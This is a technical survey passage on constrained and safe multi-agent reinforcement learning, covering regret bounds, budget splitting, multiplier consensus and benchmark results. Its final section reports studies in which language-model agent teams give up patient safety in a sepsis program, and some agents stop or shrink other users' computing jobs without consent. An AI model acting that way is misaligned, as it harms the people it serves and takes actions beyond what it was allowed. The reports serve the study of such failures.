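Nature plays column 2 until the agent has been cautious in at least a quarter of all rounds so far. This must eventually happen, because against column 2 alone the agent must be cautious at least half the time. Nature then plays column 1 for equally many rounds and repeats the pattern. At the end of each repetition, Nature has played each column equally often, so the best reward in hindsight is 1. But the agent was cautious in at least a quarter of the rounds before the last switch to column 1, and those rounds make up at least half of the total. The agent was therefore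 cautious in at least an eighth of all rounds, and its average reward is at most 7/8.

The agent needed to be cautious when it made its choice, and its caution turned out to be wasted only because Nature later changed its behaviour. If the agent had stayed bold in the hope of that change, Nature could have kept playing column 2 and pushed the agent over budget.

The agent can always reach a lower target, the convex hull of the hindsight reward. This is the highest convex function of $q$ that never exceeds the hindsight reward. In the counterexample it is $1-q$, so when Nature plays both columns equally often, the target is ½ instead of 1. Nature could play column 1 for one long period, in which the best reward is 1, and column 2 for another, in which it is 0. An agent that must be within budget at the end of each period may get only the average of the two. Mannor and colleagues prove that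 with a single constraint, the agent cannot reach any higher continuous target.

Their strategy uses calibrated forecasts. When a calibrated forecaster gives column 2 a 30% chance, column 2 occurs about 30% of the time. The agent forecasts Nature's next choice and plays its best action within the budget against that forecast. At the time, there was no known efficient way to make such forecasts in general, so they used simpler forecasters in their experiments.

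The agent can reach the hindsight reward whenever that reward is already convex. This is true if only one side affects the cost and the agent can always meet its limit. For the repair robot, if we treat each visit to the normal state as a round, the budget allows one breakdown every nine rounds, and the best reward in hindsight is $1+2/(9d)$ per round, where $d$ is now the average chance of damage. This is also convex for $d$ between 0.5 and 1, so a robot with calibrated forecasts can match the best fixed policy in the long run, even against a forklift that tries to predict it.

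When the other agents also learn, even a reachable hindsight target is limited because it takes their past actions as given, although they might have acted differently if the agent had.

### Costs that change from one episode to the next

Recent work on CMDPs accepts the impossibility result and looks for weaker assumptions or targets under which learning is possible. The easiest case is when only the rewards change arbitrarily and the costs come from a fixed distribution. *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) gives the first bounds on regret and violation in this case for large state spaces described by linear features. Both bounds grow as $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ episodes. A later algorithm by Yu and colleagues lowers this to $\sqrt T$.

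With fixed cost distributions, a known safe starting policy again lets the agent avoid violations from the first episode, with high probability. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, build on a method that draws either the safe policy or a promising new one at the start of each episode. Suppose the limit is 1, the safe policy costs 0.8 and the new one might cost up to 1.6. The agent must choose the safe policy three quarters of the time. If the safe policy cost 0.4, half the time would be enough. Zuo and Stradi therefore have the agent look for a safer starting policy before it tries to increase its reward, and prove the resulting regret is the best possible up to logarithmic factors.

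When the costs themselves change arbitrarily, one solution is to compare the agent only with policies that meet the limit in every episode. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2025) do this in *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints*. They obtain regret and violation of order $\sqrt T$, without letting safe episodes offset unsafe ones, but the agent has to see the full cost function after each episode. The comparison policies can also be easy to match. In the counterexample, a policy that is safe against both columns can be bold at most half the time. It earns only ¼ when Nature plays both columns equally often, while the reachable target is ½. Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues (2019) had proposed a compromise in *Cautious regret minimization*, where the comparison policy must meet the budget over every window of a set length.

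Another solution is to aim for a fraction of the best reward. In *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2025) scale costs to lie between −1 and 1, with a limit of 0, and let $\rho$ be the margin by which some safe policy stays below the limit in every episode. Over $T$ episodes, their algorithm keeps total violation to order $\sqrt T$ and earns at least a fraction $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the best reward possible without the limit, minus a regret of order $\sqrt T$. This fraction is achievable because a mixture that gives the best policy weight $\rho/(1+\rho)$ and the safe policy the remaining weight always meets the limit. With $\rho=0.25$, the safe policy contributes a cost of at most $-0.25\times0.8=-0.2$ and the best policy contributes at most $1\times0.2=0.2$, so the total is at most 0.

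The guaranteed share in this example is only a fifth of the best reward, and it falls to zero if there is no margin. The violation bound also lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones when the costs are adversarial.

The bounds can also depend on how much the costs change. Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, in *Taming Adversarial Constraints in CMDPs*, obtain regret and violation of order $\sqrt T+C$, where $C$ measures changes in both rewards and costs. Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026), in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, count only changes in the costs, but for problems with a single state. Ignoring constants, suppose that in 100 of 10,000 rounds the cost of one action differs by 1 from its usual value. Then $C$ and $\sqrt T$ are both about 100, and the agent loses little. If the cost differs in 1,000 rounds, the bound allows an average violation of about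 0.1 per round. Such a bound may suit an agent when the other agents have nearly finished learning, but if they keep changing, $C$ can grow as fast as $T$ and the bound becomes useless.

Like the methods for a single learner, all these CMDP algorithms need fixed transition probabilities. They can therefore handle another learner that changes an agent's costs, but not a forklift that changes how often the robot breaks down. Shimkin and Shwartz's method handles the forklift too, but its target is lower.

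### A fixed share for each agent

Agents do not need to predict each other if each controls its own transitions and their shared cost is a sum of one term per agent. The designer can then divide the budget among them in advance. Each agent's cost depends only on its own policy, so a policy that keeps the agent within its share does so whatever the others learn. If every agent stays within its share, the total stays within the budget, even if they all change their policies at once.

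The disadvantage is that the designer may divide the budget badly. Suppose two robots have a total damage budget of 0.2. The first earns $1+3y$ and the second $1+5y$, where $y$ is the robot's own damage frequency. With equal shares, they earn 1.3 and 1.5, or 2.8 together. If the second robot gets the whole budget, they earn 1 and 2, or 3.0 together, which is the maximum. To choose this split, the designer has to know in advance which robot gains more from taking risks.

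Even if the agents affect each other's transitions, an agent can keep to a fixed share by planning for the worst case, as the robot beside the forklift did. The designer must ensure that each agent has a policy that stays within its share whatever the others do. The team gives up some performance for this guarantee, because some agents may have the wrong share and each leaves part of its share unused when the others behave well.

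### Agreeing on a price

*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus for Separable Dynamics* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) lets the agents adjust their shares while they work. Before deployment, each agent trains alone and learns how to respond to every value of the multiplier, as in the single-agent method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues.

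During operation, each of the $N$ agents keeps its own copy $\lambda_i$ of the multiplier for the total budget $b$. After each step it compares its own cost $c_i$ with an equal share of the budget, and then moves its multiplier towards the average $\bar\lambda_i$ of its neighbours' multipliers:

$$\lambda_i\leftarrow\max\Big(0,\ \lambda_i+\eta\big(c_i-\tfrac bN\big)\Big),\qquad \lambda_i\leftarrow\lambda_i-\epsilon\,(\lambda_i-\bar\lambda_i).$$

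In the two-robot example, the second step raises the total reward from 2.8 to 3.0. Without it, the first robot's multiplier settles around 3 and the second's around 5, and each robot uses 0.1. If the robots keep their multipliers equal, the common value settles around 5. The first robot then always moves slowly, because risk is worth only 3 to it, and the second uses the whole budget on average. Neither robot needs to know the other's reward.

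Amaya-Corredor and colleagues test the method on simulated buildings that have solar panels and batteries and must keep their average grid use below 27% of peak demand. In the main test, two buildings need twice as much energy as the others. When the two buildings could not exchange messages with neighbours, their multipliers rose to the highest permitted value, and the group met the limit only by postponing more and more demand. With messages, the buildings stayed within the limit and met their demand, at a cost within 0.2% of a centrally computed solution. The method also ran with 1,000 agents.

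Letting the multipliers vary was important too. When the researchers trained policies with 414 fixed pairs of multipliers, one for the grid limit and one for unmet demand, only seven pairs produced policies that met both requirements.

The agents get a better split than with fixed shares, but a weaker guarantee. The total meets the budget only in the long run, and only if every agent cooperates. An agent that always reported a multiplier of 0, for example, would keep pulling its neighbours' multipliers down and could lead them to overspend.

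The bound on violations also assumes that each agent's cost changes gradually with its multiplier. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues argue that neural networks behave this way, but the repair robot's exact best policy jumps from "always fast" to "always slow" at a single value of the multiplier. The bound includes each policy's approximation error, and these errors add up across agents, so even small ones could matter in a group of 1,000.

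The method requires that no agent affects another's transitions and that rewards and costs are both sums of separate terms. Buildings on a common grid can meet these conditions, as can vehicles that plan their own routes but share charging stations. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues exclude traffic congestion, where one vehicle's choices change the others' travel times, along with much of multi-robot coordination and competitive games. The forklift beside the repair robot violates the condition on transitions, and two cars that might collide violate the condition on costs.

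## Measured results from training several constrained agents

Buildings on a shared power grid can agree on a price because no building affects the others' batteries, but robots that carry a load together do affect one another. The robots also have far too many states for a table of action probabilities, unlike the two agents on Alatur and colleagues' 16-cell grid, so engineers train them with neural networks. The proofs then hold only approximately, so researchers have to measure how often the trained robots break their limits.

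### One network update at a time

In *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021), Shangding Gu and colleagues introduced two methods that later studies often use as baselines. In the first, MACPO, the agents update their networks one after another, and each takes into account the changes that earlier agents have just made. This resembles Alatur and colleagues' turn-taking, except that every agent updates in every round.

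For a team with one shared cost, *SafeDiSTL* writes agent $i$'s update as

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & g_i^\top\Delta_i\\
\text{subject to}\quad & e_i+b_i^\top\Delta_i\le 0,\\
& \tfrac12\,\Delta_i^\top H_i\,\Delta_i\le\delta.
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the change in the agent's network parameters, $g_i$ and $b_i$ are the slopes of the estimated reward and cost, and $e_i$ is the estimated cost minus the budget. The last line limits how far the policy may move, and $H_i$ describes how strongly the parameters affect the action probabilities. The agent then tries the step and shortens it if necessary. If no permitted change would meet the budget, the agent takes a step chosen only to lower the cost.

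*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that, in theory, the reward never falls from one round to the next and the constraints hold in every round. The theory assumes that the agents start within their budgets, and it doesn't show that the policies converge. *SafeDiSTL* notes that, in practice, agents estimate the slopes from samples and treat curved functions as straight lines, so real networks can still exceed the budget.

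A straight-line forecast can underestimate how often the repair robot is damaged. If a single parameter $\theta$ sets its probability of moving fast in the normal state to $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and that probability is now 10%, the robot is damaged on 4.8% of steps. Raising $\theta$ by 1.28 would bring the forecast to exactly 10%, but the true figure would be 12.5%. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* sets the step limit $\delta$ to 0.0065 for one set of simulated robots. If we apply this limit in the repair robot's normal state, $\theta$ can rise by only 0.38, which gives a forecast of 6.3% and a true figure of 6.5%. Short steps keep the error small, but even a small error can put a robot that is already at its budget over it.

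The second method, MAPPO-Lagrangian, adds multipliers to multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO), a widely used way to train teams for reward alone. Each agent favours actions with a high value of $A_R-\lambda A_C$, where $A_R$ and $A_C$ are the extra reward and cost of an action compared with the policy's average. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes it as quicker to run and easier to implement than MACPO, but not guaranteed to satisfy hard constraints.

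In many of the benchmark tasks for these methods, several agents control different joints of one simulated body. The code page for *Multi Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* describes a task where an agent incurs a cost of 1 if the robot topples or comes within 1.8 metres of a wall, so an agent can incur a cost for a fall that another agent's joints caused. The page also shows a safe run of MACPO and an unsafe run of MAPPO-Lagrangian on the same task, but single runs can't show how often either method is safe.

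Sequential updates also become awkward in large teams, because each agent needs to know about all the others. *Scalable Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang et al., 2024) proves that agents updating in sequence can still improve the joint policy and meet the constraints when each uses information only from a limited neighbourhood.

### Which robot should pay for a collision?

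When three robots push a package towards a goal and it hits an obstacle, MAPPO-Lagrangian gives all three the same cost signal, even if only one could have steered the package clear. *SafeDiSTL* instead divides the cost according to how much each robot's action affected the collision.

The method defines an episode's cost as its worst violation, such as the deepest overlap between the package's safety margin and an obstacle. Step $t$ adds cost only if its violation exceeds the worst so far, and the added cost $\Delta c_t$ is the difference. Without discounting, these increases sum to the episode's worst violation.

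A simulator that can calculate derivatives then shows how strongly each agent's action at step $t$ affected the team's safety over the whole episode. If $z_{i,t}$ is the size of this effect for agent $i$, its charge is

$$\tilde c_{i,t}=N\,\Delta c_t\,\frac{z_{i,t}}{\sum_j z_{j,t}},$$

where $N$ is the number of agents. For example, if the worst overlap grows by 0.06 and three robots' effects are in the ratio 3:2:1, their charges are 0.09, 0.06 and 0.03. The average charge is still 0.06. The multiplier responds to the undivided team cost, so the method doesn't give each robot a separate share of the budget.

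The transport task had three agents and one obstacle, the navigation task had four agents, and the traffic control task had six. In navigation, the agents had to stay close enough together to communicate. In traffic control, they had to keep the number of vehicles in a city's core below about 8,786. The paper does not give the budget's numerical value. For transport and navigation, it reports how many test episodes had no violations and how many of those also reached the goal, which it calls safe success. For traffic control, the table shows completed trips relative to MAPPO. The table gives averages over six training runs, plus or minus one standard deviation.

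| Method | Transport, no violation | Transport, safe success | Navigation, no violation | Navigation, safe success | Traffic, trips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MAPPO, reward only | 10.4 ± 3.8% | 8.8 ± 4.4% | 0.9 ± 1.0% | 0.8 ± 1.0% | 100% |
| MACPO | 9.1 ± 3.9% | 0% | 31.3 ± 4.4% | 4.4 ± 2.0% | 47.6 ± 0.7% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.4 ± 2.5% | 7.0 ± 3.7% | 56.6 ± 10.6% | 32.8 ± 8.6% | 42.5 ± 1.6% |
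| SafeDiSTL with equal charges | 74.4 ± 6.3% | 0.2 ± 0.4% | 2.6 ± 2.6% | 2.6 ± 2.6% | 78.6 ± 1.8% |
| SafeDiSTL | 82.0 ± 5.9% | 35.6 ± 9.6% | 54.7 ± 8.3% | 43.9 ± 4.4% | 71.4 ± 6.6% |

MACPO did badly in these experiments despite its theory. In transport, it was no safer than a method that ignores the constraint, and it never reached the goal. SafeDiSTL's agents share one network, while MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian train a separate network for each agent, which may explain some of the difference in results.

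The row with equal charges is a better test of attribution, because it keeps the other parts of SafeDiSTL. Robots with equal charges mostly avoided the obstacle but almost never delivered the package. Attribution helped a lot in transport and navigation but not in traffic, where agents with equal charges completed more trips than agents trained with SafeDiSTL. With equal charges, the core was over its limit for only 0.5% as long as under MAPPO, compared with 0.3% for SafeDiSTL.

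Even the best method is far from safe. With three obstacles, SafeDiSTL's transport robots avoided violations in only 17.4% of episodes, slightly less often than MAPPO-Lagrangian's, and completed the task safely in 3.5%. The attribution also doesn't distinguish agents that raise the risk of a violation from those that lower it, so a robot that pushes hard to keep the package away from an obstacle may be assigned the most blame.

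### What a multiplier enforces

Primal-dual training can satisfy the constraint it enforces and still violate the safety requirement the designer intended. Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang (2022), in *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, consider systems that are safe when some function $C(x)$ of the state is at most 0. For example, $C$ could measure how far the voltage at a connection between several buildings exceeds its limit. The designer wants $C(x)\le 0$ at all times, but the usual penalty, $\lambda C(x)$, limits only the average of $C$ under the occupancy measure.

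Very safe states can therefore offset unsafe ones, as very safe answers did in Safe RLHF. Discounting weakens the link further. Tabas and colleagues say the occupancy measure describes behaviour up to an effective horizon, often set at $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. The original MACPO experiments used $\gamma=0.99$, which gives a horizon of 100 steps, but their episodes lasted 1,000 or 2,000 steps.

They suggest two replacements for $C(x)$ in the penalty. The first counts violations above a tolerance $\alpha$:

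$$\mathbf 1[C(x)\ge\alpha]-\delta.$$

When the multiplier method meets this constraint, the discounted share of time with $C(x)\ge\alpha$ is at most $\delta$. The second replacement, $\max(C(x)-\alpha,0)-\delta$, limits the severity of violations by keeping the average of $C$ over the worst $1-\beta$ share of discounted time at or below $\alpha+\delta/(1-\beta)$. Both constraints apply to a share of steps, not to each run, so some runs can still be much worse than others.

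Tabas and colleagues tested these penalties on two agents with separate rewards and a shared constraint. Each agent's goal is to reach its own landmark, but the sum of their position coordinates must not exceed 0, and it would if both agents reached their landmarks. In the first test, $\alpha$ and $\delta$ were both 0.1, so the sum could reach 0.1 on at most 10% of discounted time. In measurements taken throughout five training runs, the counting penalty enforced this limit better than the usual one. In the test of severity, the usual penalty made the agents too cautious, so they gave up reward to keep the risk lower than the designers required. A limit on the average can therefore be too strict as well as too loose, because it doesn't control the bad cases directly.

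The agents were not safe while they were learning, however. They first learned to approach the landmarks, which took them out of the safe region, and only later learned to back off. Learning separate estimates of future reward and future cost helped, because an agent can combine the two with a new multiplier as soon as it changes, whereas a single estimate of penalised reward would be out of date. Tabas and colleagues leave open whether some agents have to give up more reward than others to satisfy a shared constraint.

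Silva's five network-defense agents share three budgets for each 500-step episode: 50 restorations of a computer, which take it offline, 10 responses without visible evidence of an attack, and 20 firewall changes. Silva tested each main method on three training seeds, with 200 episodes per seed. A reward-only team averaged 355.4 restorations per episode and exceeded the restoration budget every time. The same design with multipliers averaged 15.5, well below the limit of 50, but still exceeded it in 0.3% of episodes.

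A more elaborate design, which also estimates the risk of very bad episodes, averaged 48.2 restorations, within the budget of 50. The policy would therefore be feasible in a CMDP with that budget, even though 13.8% of episodes exceeded the limit. The simpler team's good result may not come from its multipliers alone, because its agents also follow a fallback rule when a budget runs out.

### Trained teams with limits at every step

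Other methods try to prevent every violation. Zeyang Li and Navid Azizan's turn-taking method, from *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, requires a safety function $h(x)$ to stay at or above 0 in every state. To tell whether they can stay safe from a given state, the agents learn a value that looks ahead:

$$V(x)=\gamma_h\min\big(h(x),\,V(x')\big),$$

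where $x'$ is the next state under their safety policies and $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor. A car that is too close to a wall to stop in time may not have broken the limit yet, so $h(x)$ is still positive, but $V(x)$ is already negative. Choosing only actions that keep $V$ at 0 or above is safe in a finite problem with exact calculations. The neural-network version, MADAC, relies on a multiplier to discourage unsafe actions and loses the strict guarantee.

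Li and Azizan tested MADAC on three robots, with two, three or four agents controlling different joints of the same robot. Every robot had limits on its posture. Two also had a speed limit, and the third had to avoid zigzag walls. They plotted total violations throughout training over five seeds. Reward-only methods violated the limits heavily. By the end of training, MADAC earned much more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian and was at least as safe as both. MACPO struggled to reach zero violations even on the simplest robot.

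On that robot, MACPO had fewer violations than MADAC early in training. MADAC's agents quickly learned to run fast, which broke the speed limit, and then had to learn to slow down. The final policies alone would not show this difference. Comparing the methods also favours MADAC somewhat, because Gu and colleagues designed MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian for limits on expected total cost.

A fixed safety controller can protect agents while they are still learning. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called HMM, in which each agent's network only chooses where to go next. A controller with no learned parameters then turns this choice into a movement that keeps the agent a safe distance from its nearest neighbours and obstacles. Each agent has its own limits, and the aim is never to violate them at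 any step.

With three agents, between 98.6% and 99.9% of agents stayed safe for a whole test episode, depending on the task, with a standard deviation of at most 0.31 percentage points. During training, fewer than 2% of agents violated a limit. Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to two causes. The controller acts in discrete steps although its theory assumes continuous time, and an agent may ignore or be unable to see some of its neighbours.

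Most of this safety comes from the controller. In one task, agents that simply headed for their goals stayed safe 32.2% of the time. Adding the controller raised this to 97.6%, but only 49.2% of agents were both safe and successful, because many got stuck. When learned subgoals were added too, 99.8% were safe and 87.3% succeeded. The method needs a good model of how the agents move, and Guo and colleagues say it is less suitable for tasks such as carrying objects, where physical contact is complicated.

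### New partners after training

An agent that is safe with its training partners may not be safe with others. The table shows what each experiment measured and whether the other agents changed.

| Experiment | Agents | Who bears the cost | Limit | When measured | Other agents after training |
|---|---:|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDiSTL | 3, 4 or 6 | Team | Budget on worst violation, value not given | After training | Same |
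| Tabas and colleagues, first test | 2 | Both agents | 10% of discounted time above tolerance | During training | Same |
| Silva | 5 | Team | 50 restorations, 10 unsupported responses and 20 firewall changes per episode | Test episodes | Same partners, new attacker |
| MADAC | 2, 3 or 4 | Team | No violation at any step | During training | Same |
| Guo and colleagues | 3 | Each agent | No violation at any step | During and after training | Up to 21 agents |

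None of these experiments combines partners from separate training runs. The buildings in Amaya-Corredor and colleagues' study trained alone before they shared a grid, but one building could not change another's transitions. *SafeDiSTL* has six teams for each task, each from its own training run, so swapping one robot between two teams would be a simple, direct test of whether trained robots depend on their particular partners.

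Guo and colleagues added agents after training while keeping the map the same size. Their agents remained almost perfectly safe with up to 21 agents or obstacles, while the other methods failed to keep agents safe as the group grew. But the new agents followed the same trained policies and used the same controller.

The controller's safety margin also depends on both agents braking. If two agents approach each other at a closing speed $v$ and each can decelerate at $a$, the braking part of the margin is $v^2/(4a)$. If only one agent brakes, it needs $v^2/(2a)$, twice as much. At a closing speed of 4 metres per second and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, that is 4 metres instead of 2. The safety theorem assumes that every agent uses the controller, so it does not cover a car from another firm that uses a different one.

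Silva instead froze the defenders' policies and trained a new attacker against them, much as Littman had trained a challenger against a fixed soccer player. In the worst case, the constrained defenders deteriorated less than the reward-only team. This is useful evidence about an adaptive enemy, but it doesn't cover a new partner, which can cause harm unintentionally, for instance by restoring computers that the others expected to keep running.

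### Teams of language models

Two recent studies vary the number of agents while keeping the underlying language model the same. They show that safety or group performance can depend on how designers put a group together. Neither study trains agents under a safety budget or measures state-action frequencies, so neither tests whether an occupancy constraint still holds when the number of agents changes.

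*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program should detect at least 95% of cases and cost no more than \$1,000 per patient on average. It cannot do both on the 100 test patients, because 28 have sepsis and meeting the detection goal means treating at least 27 of them at \$4,000 each. Each of the remaining patients costs \$500, so the average is at least \$1,445. The experiment therefore measures which goal the agents give up.

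Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the program's detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower when a team built it than when one agent did. The drop was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6, with about 30 runs for a typical combination of model and team design. In a second task, where the agents built a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop, 3 points, while the other models lost between 12 and 17, so a model's result on one task poorly predicted its result on the other.

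Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often, noticed harm less often and were less likely to fix it when they did. Across models, the single agent's advantage fell from 24.1 points to 3.9 after the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. The result is only suggestive, because another model labelled the behaviours and had access to each run's outcome, though it had to support its labels with quotations. In the recommender task, the explanation fitted consistently for only one model.

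Reviews and group chats did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the whole system and could change any part of it. In the sepsis task, this raised the detection rate by 31.8 points over the ordinary team. A similar combination worked best in another task, where teams of eleven or twelve agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically doubtful clients.

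*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares one agent that serves everyone with teams where each user has a separate agent. It tests up to five models in 77 scenarios, usually with 20 episodes for each arrangement. In one environment, between 4 and 16 researchers share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The score is the value of the work completed, not how often anyone exceeds a limit, although the shared budget looks like a coupled constraint.

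With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible value, separate agents that could send messages achieved 30%, and separate agents without messages achieved 7%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%. Larger teams were often passive. When the number of Sonnet 5 agents rose from 4 to 16, the share that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents instead acted too freely, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, while Opus 5 never did. These episodes usually had higher total value, so a designer who looked only at the total would have missed the harm to individual users.

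Communication did not always help. In a fully booked clinic, between 17 and 52 agents each tried to get one patient an appointment. An urgent case counted as a success if the patient got an appointment in time and any displaced patient got a new one. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases without direct messages and 69.5% with them. Agents in both groups could read shared patient notes. Often the team had the facts it needed but no agent acted on them. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from any caller and book before ending the call. These instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams with direct messages from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a single agent serving every patient.
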